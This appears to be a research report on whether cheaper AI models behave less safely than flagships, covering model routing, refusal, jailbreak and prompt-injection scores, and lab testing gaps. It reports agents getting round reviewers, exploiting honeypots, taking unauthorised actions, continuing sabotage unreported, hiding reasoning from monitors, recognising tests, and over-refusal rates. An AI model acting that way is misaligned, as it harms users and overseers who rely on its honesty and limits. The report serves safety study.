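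Researchers objected that hidden changes could distort evaluations, according to WinBuzzer (2026). A tester could have recorded a weakened answer as the best Fable could do, and an undisclosed change is hard to detect from outside. Anthropic apologised and, two days after the launch, replaced the safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus. Attackers can learn from these notices which wording triggered the classifier, but Anthropic accepted that risk, as it already had for hacking and biology.

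A notice that another model handled a request helps testers work out what a test measures, but they can still misread the results. On cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers kept passing the work to Opus 4.8. A tester who ignored the notices would wrongly conclude that Fable 5 itself was no better at hacking.

### What Anthropic tested

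Anthropic ran its main alignment tests on Mythos 5 without Fable's safeguards or model switching. In about 2,900 investigations, other AI models tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic then ran about 440 investigations on Fable 5 with its safeguards and model switching on, using only scenarios designed to elicit misuse.

In over half of these conversations, at least one request fell back to Opus. Fable still appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 with its own safeguards on. This is good evidence that the fallback did not create an easy way around Fable's protections, at least for the kinds of misuse Anthropic tested.

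The smaller set didn't cover honesty or care with a user's files. Switching to the older model might help in some of these areas. In a test built from coding sessions that had gone wrong, Mythos 5 was more prone to destructive actions than Opus 4.8. But a model that takes over halfway through a task inherits another model's plan, and tests of each model alone can't measure how well it handles that.

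### DeepSeek's cancelled redirect

A company can also redirect every request for one model to another. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on September 10, 2026, and announced that from September 14 it would use Flash to answer all API requests for V4-Pro, a more expensive model (DeepSeek, 2026). Developers would have kept using the name deepseek-v4-pro and paid Flash's price. The arrangement was to last until DeepSeek released V4.1-Pro, for which it gave no date.

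DeepSeek's planned redirect of V4-Pro requests never took effect. The company announced it on September 9, postponed it the next day and dropped it on September 11, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026). DeepSeek's *Change Log* attributes the decision to keep V4-Pro to "user demand".

Customers would have saved a lot, since V4-Pro cost 13.5 yuan per million output tokens outside peak hours and Flash cost 4, according to IT之家. DeepSeek also said that Flash did better in tests by several parties on performance, speed and total running time.

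DeepSeek's published scores mostly support this. On DeepSWE, a coding test, Flash scored 74.2 and V4-Pro 62.7. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Flash scored 36.8 without tools and V4-Pro had scored 42.7. Someone who used V4-Pro for that kind of question could have got worse answers under the same model name. An October update raised Flash's score to 42.6, nearly closing the gap. The change log includes no safety results for either model.

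Caixin's *DeepSeek发V4.1-Flash取代V4-Pro 价格下调* (2026) reports complaints from developers that DeepSeek should not make this decision for them. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) describes one objection directly about alignment, from a developer of education software. The developer said that each new model follows the software's safety instructions more or less closely than the last, so every change requires another review of content safety. This is one person's account, but better benchmark scores don't remove the need for such a review. DeepSeek's notice would have left four days for it.

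The same article concedes that redirecting requests is less disruptive than shutting a model down and letting customers' software fail. DeepSeek did go ahead with a smaller redirect, which now sends requests for the retired V4-Flash to V4.1-Flash. It has also reused general names. Between 2024 and 2026, "deepseek-chat" referred to a series of models from V2 to V4-Flash, so a safety result for that name means little without a date.

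### When is a less capable model safer?

For a dangerous request, the risk depends both on how often a model complies and on how useful its answer is:

expected harm = chance of complying × harm the answer can do.

Suppose a stronger model complies with 0.5% of requests for a cyberattack, and each answer it gives does 10 units of harm. A weaker model complies with 2%, but its answers are poorer and do only 1 unit each. The expected harm per request is 0.05 units for the stronger model and 0.02 for the weaker one, so the weaker model is safer even though it complies four times as often.

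This argument works only if a less able model does less damage when it fails. That assumption is reasonable for hacking and bioweapons, but a less able model may do more harm when it is talking to a person in distress or acting as an agent with access to somebody's files. It makes sense that Anthropic sends hacking requests to a weaker model, while OpenAI at first sent people in distress to a stronger one. A router that chooses a model only by difficulty and cost would not make this distinction.

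A cheaper model can be more capable than an expensive one. On CyberGym, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, DeepSeek's Flash scored 88.1, while the more expensive V4-Pro scored 83.3. Redirecting V4-Pro's users to Flash would have given attackers a more capable model at a lower price, unless Flash also refused more often.

When users reach a usage limit, it may be fair to compare the cheaper model with no answer at all. If a company couldn't afford to give free users unlimited access to its best model, switching them to a mini version would let them keep working, which is a real benefit for most requests. The company could still keep conversations on the stronger model when a weaker one is more likely to do harm.

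### Testing the router itself

OpenAI reported GPT-5's safety results separately for each model. It also gave developers direct access to gpt-5-thinking through the API. An outside researcher could therefore test that model thoroughly without using the router that ChatGPT's users depended on.

A test of the router would send harmful prompts through the whole product, some worded plainly and some disguised as simple questions. Testers would record which model answered each prompt and count failures across the whole system. They would then repeat the prompts from an account that had passed its usage limit, since a different model would answer. Anthropic's smaller set of tests on Fable worked roughly like this, with the classifiers and fallback switched on. For a router like GPT-5's, the lab would also need to repeat the test regularly, because the router keeps learning after release.

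## Do cheaper models behave differently from the flagship?

Cheaper models make more factual mistakes than a lab's flagship, its most capable model, and do worse on long, complicated tasks. But they aren't consistently worse at refusing harmful requests or following rules. In several of the labs' own tests, the more expensive model behaved worse.

In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, Sol is the flagship, Terra the middle model and Luna the cheapest. In the GPT-6 family, Astra ranks above Sol. Anthropic's most expensive models are Mythos and Fable, followed by Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, and Fable 5.1 costs $50 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Haiku 5.5 costs 50 cents for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*).

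### Facts, medical answers and complicated tasks

OpenAI tested all three GPT-5.6 models on HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions. The scores below are out of 100. OpenAI adjusts them for length, because longer answers otherwise tend to score higher.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5 | 57.7 | 55.7 |
| HealthBench | 57.0 | 57.0 | 55.8 |
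| HealthBench Hard | 33.1 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 |

The gaps are small except on the Professional version, which covers uses by clinicians and is the one OpenAI considers most informative. Even there, Luna scored higher than GPT-5.5 (51.8), the older and larger model that Sol replaced.

OpenAI also tested the models on conversations in which users had reported a factual error, and found that larger models tended to make fewer errors. The clearest figures are in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the updated versions of Sol and Luna that OpenAI put into ChatGPT in August 2026. It compares them with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced. Sol's rate of factual errors was roughly 60% lower than the old model's on all three sets of prompts. Luna's was also roughly 60% lower on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, but only about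 30% lower on the other two sets.

The August versions were also further apart on HealthBench Professional, where Sol scored 54.0 and Luna scored 44.1. OpenAI ran that month's safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings. If it did the same for HealthBench, the small model may depend more on thinking before it answers. But the August models differ from the July ones in other ways, so this is only a guess.

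Another OpenAI test measures whether a coding agent can finish a task without overwriting the user's changes to the same files. Sol did better than Terra and Luna on complex versions of these tasks. The result matters for alignment because losing work harms the user whether the agent was careless or confused. However, the combined score also penalizes a model that leaves the files alone but fails the task, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean more lost data.

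In the next generation, scores follow tier less closely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports in an appendix that GPT-6 Sol and Luna both scored 60.8 on HealthBench Professional, compared with 64.7 for Astra. On the general HealthBench, Luna scored 54.5 and Sol 53.2. Sol's answers there averaged 977 characters, Luna's 1,255 and Astra's 1,760. Sol and Luna both scored lower on this test than their GPT-5.6 counterparts, and OpenAI connects the drop to their much shorter answers, which left out details the graders were looking for. Shorter answers, which also save money, can therefore affect a model's score as much as its tier does.

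### Refusing harmful requests

The cheap model often does as well as the expensive one on disallowed content. The table gives the August results for Sol and Luna as the percentage of responses that did not violate OpenAI's policies.

| Test | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| Non-violent crime | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Extremism | 90.6 | 92.5 |
| Hate | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| Gore | 76.5 | 86.5 |
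| Sexual content | 91.4 | 97.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 92.2 | 96.6 |
| Self-harm, standard test | 93.4 | 93.2 |
| Self-harm, long simulated conversations | 90.1 | 91.1 |

Luna scored higher than Sol on five of the nine tests, including the two with the widest gaps, gore and sexual content. OpenAI doesn't say whether the differences are statistically significant, and most are small enough that they may not be. OpenAI built these tests from difficult cases, so both models would do better in ordinary use.

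Scores on the long self-harm conversations differed more between generations than between tiers. GPT-5.5 Instant had scored 96.7, clearly higher than both new models, which were within a point of each other. OpenAI called Sol's decline statistically significant, but saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users.

OpenAI's biology tests also include harmless questions, to catch models that refuse too much. GPT-5.6 Luna gave safe responses to 94.6% of the most dangerous prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol to 94.3%, and each refused 1.1% of the harmless ones. GPT-6 Luna was slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra in both respects. It gave safe responses to 98.5% of the dangerous prompts, compared with 99.8% for Astra, and refused 4.2% of the harmless ones, compared with 2.2%.

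Anthropic's budget model, Haiku 5.5, refused about 82.6% of malicious requests when operating a computer, more than either Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026). Two weeks before releasing Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had tested Opus 5.5 as an agent that writes code and operates a computer. Of the models evaluated in that test, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often and helped most often with legitimate security work.

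Haiku 5.5 doesn't seem to have achieved this by refusing everything. In ordinary chat, it gave a harmless response to 99.71% of harmful requests and wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless ones, down from 3.05% for Haiku 4.5. These tests used a near-final version of the system prompt for Anthropic's own site. Without a system prompt, as a developer might run it, Haiku 5.5 did worse than Haiku 4.5 in long conversations about weapons.

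Opus 5.5, the model that refused least, is also the most useful to an attacker. With its cybersecurity safeguards off, it completed 67.6% of a set of multi-stage hacking challenges, compared with 46.1% for Sonnet 5.5 and 3.3% for a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5. Anthropic ran the refusal tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, which are stricter for Opus than for Haiku. Anthropic may be relying on those safeguards to stop attacks while training Opus to be useful to defenders, in which case Opus's low refusal rate is partly deliberate.

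### Jailbreaks and hidden instructions

The flagship has a clearer advantage when someone is trying to defeat the model's training. For GPT-6, OpenAI had attacker models write jailbreak prompts designed to work on earlier GPT models. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that each model resisted.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
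| Biology, high risk | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

Astra scored best in every row of the table. On severe biology requests, it let through 1.8% of the attacks, while Luna let through 27%, about 15 times as many. But Luna beat Sol on cybersecurity by more than the margin of error. OpenAI says some of Luna's higher jailbreak scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse, so its resistance to jailbreaks could be weaker than it appears from those scores.

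The difference between generations is even larger. GPT-6 Luna resisted far more of these attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship released two months earlier. That comparison favors the new models, because the attackers were trying to break the old ones. OpenAI had also used some of the same attackers to generate data for its new robustness training, though half the test prompts came from an attacker it had kept out of that training.

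Resistance to prompt injection doesn't consistently rise with price. In one test of the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI hid malicious instructions in search results and the output of other tools. Terra, the mid-priced model, did best with a score of 0.946, where 1 is perfect, followed by Sol at 0.910 and Luna at 0.897. On similar attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services, all three scored at least 0.999.

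Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models in coding and computer-use tasks at resisting attackers who adapted to its defences. But Pogorelec reports that it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Most of its remaining weakness on that benchmark was in using a computer through its graphical interface. The second result probably matters more to a customer who plans to use a cheap model for browsing, since Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for that kind of work.

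### Breaking rules to finish a task

OpenAI's tests of misaligned actions provide the strongest evidence against the idea that cheaper models are less aligned. In one test, an automatic reviewer denies a coding agent's command, and testers check whether the agent tries to get around the denial. In another, the agent works on a very hard hacking problem that includes a "honeypot", a tempting shortcut it isn't supposed to exploit.

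OpenAI also let agents discover a message board that other AI agents seemed to be using. OpenAI counted how often the tested agents tried to communicate there and how often they then took a particular unauthorised action.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round the reviewer | 7.3% | 4.3% | 0% | 0% | some attempts, none successful |
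| Tried to exploit the honeypot | 59.6% | 19.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tried to contact the other agents | 84% | not given | 27% | 26% | 0% |
| Took the unauthorised action | 52% | not given | 0% | 11% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the honeypot three times as often as Luna. About 89% of Sol's attempts succeeded, compared with about 50% of Luna's, so ability explains part of the difference in damage but not the difference in attempts. Sol's persistence at high effort may again be the cause, since OpenAI ran both this test and the reviewer test on GPT-5.6 at maximum reasoning effort.

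Low ability can also make a model look well behaved. GPT-6 Luna found the message board in only 76% of runs, compared with at least 96% for the other models. OpenAI counted only the runs where the model found the board, but a model that understands its surroundings less well may still be less likely to notice a chance to misbehave in those runs.

GPT-6 Luna tried to get round the reviewer, but the two larger GPT-6 models never did. GPT-6 Sol took the unauthorised action in 11% of runs, while Astra never took it. Neither result establishes a trend, especially as the cheapest model did best on the message board and the middle one did worst.

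OpenAI also replayed about 50,000 coding tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Sol in place of the original model. It flagged GPT-6 Sol for serious misbehaviour 42 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 66 times on the same tasks, a fall of 36%. Astra's flags fell by roughly half in a similar test, so the flagship may behave slightly better in realistic work, but the counts are small and the two tests used different numbers of tasks.

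### Anthropic's behavioural audit

Anthropic's main alignment test is its automated behavioural audit. An AI model called the investigator plays a user and tries to draw out bad behaviour, and another model judges the result. The investigator can write the tested model's system prompt, invent the output of its tools, write replies on its behalf, or rewind a conversation and try again. For Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method. The judge scored each session on roughly 30 qualities, such as honesty and willingness to help with misuse.

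Cheaper models sometimes do better than more expensive ones on alignment measures. Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, compared favourably with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 on many of the alignment measures in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had beaten Mythos 5 on a variety of measures in its alignment audit. Opus 5 sells for half the price of Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. Opus 5.5, also priced below the top tier, then achieved the best audit scores of any model so far, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

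Sonnet 5 is the main counterexample. In the model's June 2026 system card, Anthropic found it better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 but less well aligned than recent Opus and Mythos models. Age can't explain the gap, because one of those models, Opus 4.8, was already on sale when Sonnet 5 came out. Sonnet 5's successor, Sonnet 5.5, did as well or better on most measures of alignment (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026)).

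A model can score better on alignment and still pose a greater risk. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic described that model as both its best-aligned to date and probably its greatest alignment risk. The model misbehaved less often, but it was capable enough to do much more harm when it did. Similarly, Anthropic judged the alignment risk from Sonnet 5, a model lower in its range, to be very low but still higher than for earlier Sonnet models, even though Sonnet 5 behaved better than its predecessor.

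Some of the smaller models also gave a transcript a better rating when told that Claude had written it, a bias that could matter if a company uses a cheap model to check another model's work. In Anthropic's tests, Haiku 4.5 clearly showed this bias, and Sonnet 4.6 showed it to a lesser extent. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the effect was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, according to *Section 4b*, which summarises another part of the same card.

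*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the audit's evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they assess, so they may agree because they share the same assumptions. The audit might therefore miss a problem that all Claude models share, whatever their size.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October as one of several cases where Claude took unintended actions on real websites during evaluations or internal use. *Fortune* reported that the tip was marked as spam and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

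A single case can't show that small models are more likely to do this. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many similar tasks Haiku and the larger models carried out. If Haiku did ten times as many because it was cheap, it would cause about ten times as many incidents even at the same rate per task. Haiku 4.5 was also nine months old by then, and a newer model of the same size might have behaved differently. Large models have caused serious incidents too, as when GPT-5.6 Sol cleaned up the wrong virtual machines.

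### How well each model can disguise its reasoning

The cheaper models have less control over their chain of thought, which makes it harder for them to hide a plan from a monitor. Anthropic's and OpenAI's refusal tests don't measure this advantage. GPT-5.6 Terra's control stayed at the low level of earlier models, while Sol's rose above it. OpenAI didn't test Luna's.

The gap grew with GPT-6. On chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, while GPT-6 Sol did so 23.2% of the time. In one example, testers asked a history question and told the models to think about anything except the question. Sol's reasoning stayed on the question and acknowledged near the end that this broke the rule. Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk, and it still gave the right answer.

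OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Sol was worse than Astra at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought, so companies may find the cheaper model easier to supervise. Size is not the only factor, though, because GPT-5.5 scored 1.7% on the same measure, less than a tenth of GPT-6 Sol's rate.

### Tests by Google and by outsiders

Google's model cards contain little evidence about whether Flash, its cheaper line, behaves differently from Pro. In 2025, Google usually compared a model's safety with that of its predecessor in the same line. For instance, it compared Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The early 2.5 Flash's automated safety scores were 4.1% worse for text and 9.6% worse for images than its predecessor's. These comparisons show whether each line is improving, but not which line is safer.

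Independent researchers have mostly compared open models, whose sizes are known. Deniz and colleagues found that safety improves only slowly beyond about 4 billion weights. If commercial models follow the same curve, and Luna and Haiku are well past that size, then size alone should make only a modest difference in safety between tiers. This is hard to check because the labs don't publish their models' sizes.

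### Size, age, training and effort

Cheaper and more expensive models in the same family can differ in more than size. They can also differ in when the lab trained them, what safety training they had, how long they reason and how often they detect that they are being tested.

A model's age often affects its behavior more than its price does. Pogorelec reports that Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious coding requests, compared with 66.6% for Haiku 4.5. Haiku 5.5 is also far more capable. It scored 1620 on a test of professional work, compared with 735 for Haiku 4.5 and 1840 for Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026)). Comparing this year's cheap model with last year's flagship therefore mostly measures progress in training.

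Safety training can also matter more than model size. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Haiku 4.5 Achieves Perfect Alignment Evaluation Score* cites a statement by Anthropic that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on a test that gives models a reason to blackmail somebody. Anthropic found that training on prompts similar to the test cut the blackmail rate but did not improve behaviour on a separate alignment assessment. Teaching the principles behind good behaviour worked better. If small models can learn this as well as large ones, labs have no technical reason to offer cheaper models that behave worse.

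There is some reason to doubt that perfect score, however. Anthropic chose not to publish the full results of this set of tests for Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it thought it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust the results to show what it would do in a real situation (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Newer and larger models may be better at recognising when they are being tested. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of this in Astra's reasoning 8.83% of the time, GPT-6 Sol's 4.76% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.56%. A flagship could therefore look better aligned than a cheap model partly because it more often recognises a test and behaves well in response. When OpenAI left out every task where any of the three models showed such signs, GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so test awareness stated in the models' reasoning doesn't explain that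 improvement.

Anthropic also looks inside the model for awareness of being tested, including when the model doesn't mention it. In its most recent figures, this awareness appeared to shape a real choice in 32% of the audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The percentages rise in order of release, not price. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Until it does, small differences between tiers on the audit are weak evidence that the tiers behave differently.

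Reasoning effort makes the comparison harder still, because customers choose it separately from the model. In Willison's pelican test, a drawing by Haiku 5.5 cost 0.09 cents at low effort and 3.4 cents at maximum, a 36-fold difference. OpenAI's August results for Sol and Luna come from the lowest effort settings, and its honeypot results come from the highest. Luna did relatively well on both, but the tests measure such different behaviour that comparing them doesn't show how more reasoning would affect either model.

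OpenAI's GPT-6 family offers the best chance of isolating the effect of model size, because OpenAI says that Sol and Luna had the same types of data and training as Astra. The most worrying evidence from that family is Luna's weaker resistance to jailbreaks, which could come from having fewer weights, less robustness training or a different amount of reasoning. OpenAI could separate these causes by giving models of several sizes identical safety training and running the same attacks at every reasoning effort level.

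Cheaper models are probably systematically less accurate on facts, since the gap appeared in both the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 and a smaller model has less room to store facts. They are probably also systematically weaker at complicated agent tasks, which can cause harm when a model loses track of what it is allowed to change. For refusals and misaligned actions, the order of the tiers changes from one test to the next, so a customer can't predict these behaviors from a model's price, and a lab can't predict them by testing only its flagship.

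## Do labs test the version they serve, and do any rules require it?

Labs only partly test the versions they serve, and the rules only partly require it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its most detailed alignment tests only on Sol, and neither of its system cards for the family gives the numerical precision of the models customers use. Company frameworks and the main laws mostly call for a new assessment when a model becomes more capable or changes substantially. A cheaper version that is no more capable but refuses a little less often may not meet either condition.

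### Which GPT-5.6 models got which tests

OpenAI ran a basic set of safety tests on all three models and the more elaborate tests only on Sol, or only on Sol and Terra. In this table, "no" means the July card reports no result for that model.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous biology requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resisting prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking challenges | Yes | Yes | Yes |
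| Control over the chain of thought | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monitorability | Yes | No | No |
| Forecasts of disallowed content | Yes | No | No |
| Forecasts of misaligned behaviour | Yes | No | No |
| Exploiting real, well-protected software | Yes | No | No |
| Sabotage tests by outside groups | Yes | No | No |

OpenAI says it made forecasts only for Sol because it is still expanding its use of the forecasting method. To make a forecast, it takes old conversations, removes the last answer and has the new model write another, which an automatic grader then checks. OpenAI gives no reason for testing monitorability on Sol alone, or for leaving Luna out of the test of control over the chain of thought. In the GPT-6 card, it leaves Luna out of that test again and says only that this is in line with earlier cards.

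Leaving Luna out of the control test is fairly easy to defend, because a less capable model is probably worse at disguising its reasoning. That doesn't justify leaving it out of the public forecasts. OpenAI predicted that in ChatGPT, Sol would misrepresent its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. There is no public forecast of whether Luna would improve too, and an updated Luna became the default model for free users in August.

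The forecasts are also the tests that come closest to real use. OpenAI runs them at a mixture of effort levels like the one its customers use, and it checked the method by forecasting the behaviour of GPT-5.5, whose real record it already had. It measured the error as

error = the larger of (forecast / actual) and (actual / forecast).

The estimated rates were off by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. With an error factor of 1.5, a true rate of 12 in 100,000 could be estimated as 8 or 18 in 100,000. For coding tasks, the new model can't act on the original files, so another model has to simulate the results of its actions. When OpenAI showed Sol a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real, Sol picked the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the simulation were perfect.

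The outside evaluations that OpenAI describes also tested Sol. SecureBio, Irregular, METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran them. The institute gave Sol research tasks that someone had already begun to sabotage. Sol actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs, and in 76% of those it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but didn't tell the user.

Such gaps matter more now that OpenAI has rated the smaller models in a family as High capability, its second-highest danger level. It first did so with GPT-5.6, for both biology and hacking.

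### Precision, distillation and decoding

In its two GPT-5.6 cards, OpenAI describes how it filters training data, but not how it made the smaller models or how its servers run any of the models. Other labs disclose different details. The table includes Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 and the model card for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model that the Chinese lab Moonshot released in November 2025.

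| Document | Numerical precision | Distillation | Decoding method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 cards (2026) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 card (2025) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemini 2.5 report (2025) | Not stated | Used for Flash size and below | Not stated |
| Kimi K2 Thinking card (2025) | 4 bits for most weights | Not stated | Up to whoever runs it |

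Moonshot trained its model to work with 4-bit weights and ran all its published benchmarks at that precision, so the scores apply to the model people can download. The benchmarks covered abilities such as reasoning, coding and search, but did not test refusals. OpenAI also quantized most of the weights in gpt-oss, the open models it released in August 2025, to 4.25 bits during the later stages of training, and gave the figure in the model card.

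Labs probably disclose precision in these cases because they publish the weights, rather than out of concern for safety. Anyone who downloads a model can see the format of its numbers. A lab that runs a model only on its own computers may treat that detail as a commercial secret.

A lab may have tested a model at the precision it serves without saying so. If OpenAI sent its test prompts through the servers that customers use, the tests ran with the same precision and decoding as the product. The four private companies that tried to jailbreak GPT-5.6 used a special connection that, according to OpenAI, mirrored the product's behaviour. OpenAI doesn't say whether its own tests also mirrored it. If OpenAI later quantized the models further, readers of the card couldn't tell which results were out of date.

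### Low effort for safety, high effort for ability

OpenAI's choice of reasoning effort depends on the test.

| Test | Effort |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July: forecasts | A mixture like real use |
| GPT-5.6, July: monitorability by type of task | Medium |
| GPT-5.6, August: safety | Lowest in use |
| GPT-5.6, August: dangerous abilities | Highest |
| GPT-6, September: main alignment tests | Highest |

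In the August card, OpenAI says it tested safety at the lowest effort setting to capture "the vast majority of usage", and abilities at the highest to get an upper bound. Testing abilities at the highest setting is sound because ability usually rises with effort. A model that can't build a working exploit after thinking for as long as it is allowed is unlikely to build one after thinking briefly. However, in one July test, models at higher effort sometimes tuned their work too narrowly to the benchmark, which hurt their performance.

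More reasoning could make a model safer by helping it recognise a disguised request, but greater persistence could also lead it to overstep. A safety result at one effort level therefore sets no limit on the results at other levels. As with a mixture of models, the rate of unsafe behaviour across the whole service depends on how much each level is used.

Suppose 95% of answers use the lowest effort setting, and 1% of answers at that setting are unsafe, compared with 3% at higher settings. The overall unsafe rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 3% = 1.1%, so a test at the lowest setting gives a good estimate for the service as a whole. But it understates the risk threefold for someone who always chooses a higher setting. The August release gave paying subscribers on the Plus and Pro plans a slider for choosing higher settings.

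The August card also has no alignment section, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. The updated models were for ChatGPT, while Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for longer tasks, kept the July versions. So the agents most likely to delete files or misuse a password had not changed. That is a reasonable justification for skipping the coding tests, but a weaker one for skipping the forecasts of dishonesty in ordinary chats, which OpenAI had made for Sol a month earlier.

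Other OpenAI documents do have alignment sections. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October 7, has one that covers respect for restrictions and honesty about obstacles. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which introduces GPT-6.1 Terra, also has one. OpenAI also included Luna in the main alignment tests for GPT-6.

Those tests leave the opposite gap, because OpenAI ran them at maximum effort. In one of them, a model doing office work runs into a barrier, such as an "access denied" message. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Testing at maximum effort is sensible for agents that work for hours, but the results don't show how often the same models would do this after thinking briefly.

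### One name, several versions

Since August 2026, "GPT-5.6 Sol" has referred to two models. ChatGPT served the August version, while Codex still served July's. OpenAI distinguishes them by month in its card, but customers saw the same name in both products.

A model can also change after its card comes out. In May and June, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, which ChatGPT used before August. The table gives the percentage of responses that did not violate OpenAI's policies.

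| Test | Original | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 60.4 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| Sexual content | 83.6 | 98.9 | 97.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9 | 99.1 | 93.9 |
| Self-harm, long simulated conversations | 83.9 | 85.2 | 96.7 |

Most of these changes were improvements, and OpenAI published them. But anyone who relied on the original card in July would have been wrong about the gore score by 22 points, more than any gap between Sol and Luna on the August tests of disallowed content. Score changes don't always come from changes to the model, because OpenAI warns that its test results vary somewhat from run to run.

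The test setup can also be wrong. On September 22, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, the test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. The incorrect scores had been in the card for nearly three weeks.

### Using one model's results for another

OpenAI sometimes skips a test on one model because it has already tested a related one. For example, it gave its model Sol several days to find and exploit flaws in widely used, well-protected software. Sol found promising flaws but never produced a complete working attack, so OpenAI rated it below Critical, the highest danger level. OpenAI gave Terra and Luna the same rating without running the test on them, because they are smaller and did worse on easier hacking challenges.

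For a similar reason, OpenAI skipped the Critical biology tests for GPT-6 Luna, which had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests for the High level. For the August update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI also skipped the tests of whether the models could speed up AI research, because the new Sol was about as capable as the old one. And it skipped one of the three Critical biology tests because the other two were already negative and a majority decides the rating.

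Labs have good reasons not to test every configuration. A family of three models with five effort levels, two levels of precision and safeguards on or off has 60 possible configurations. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used over 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in units of NVIDIA's older A100 chip. Repeating it for every configuration would take over 42 million GPU-hours. Confirming that Luna can't do something Sol has failed to do also takes time away from tests that are more likely to find a problem.

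The argument depends on ability rising with size, which is usually but not always true. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Terra had the highest score of the three July models, and Luna beat Sol in August. OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer in these scores to avoid underestimating a model that knows the answer but won't give it. A smaller model could therefore score higher by refusing more often.

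The argument is much weaker for behaviour. Being less capable doesn't mean a smaller model will refuse as often as a larger one or be as honest. OpenAI mostly seems to accept this. It uses Sol's results to rule out dangerous abilities in Terra and Luna, but tests their refusals directly.

The same question applies to versions that use more computing, such as GPT-5.5 Pro, which has the same weights as GPT-5.5 but makes several attempts at a problem in parallel. According to neuronfeed, OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's. It tests Pro separately where the extra computing "could materially impact the relevant risks", according to the system card as quoted by 4o4-ai.

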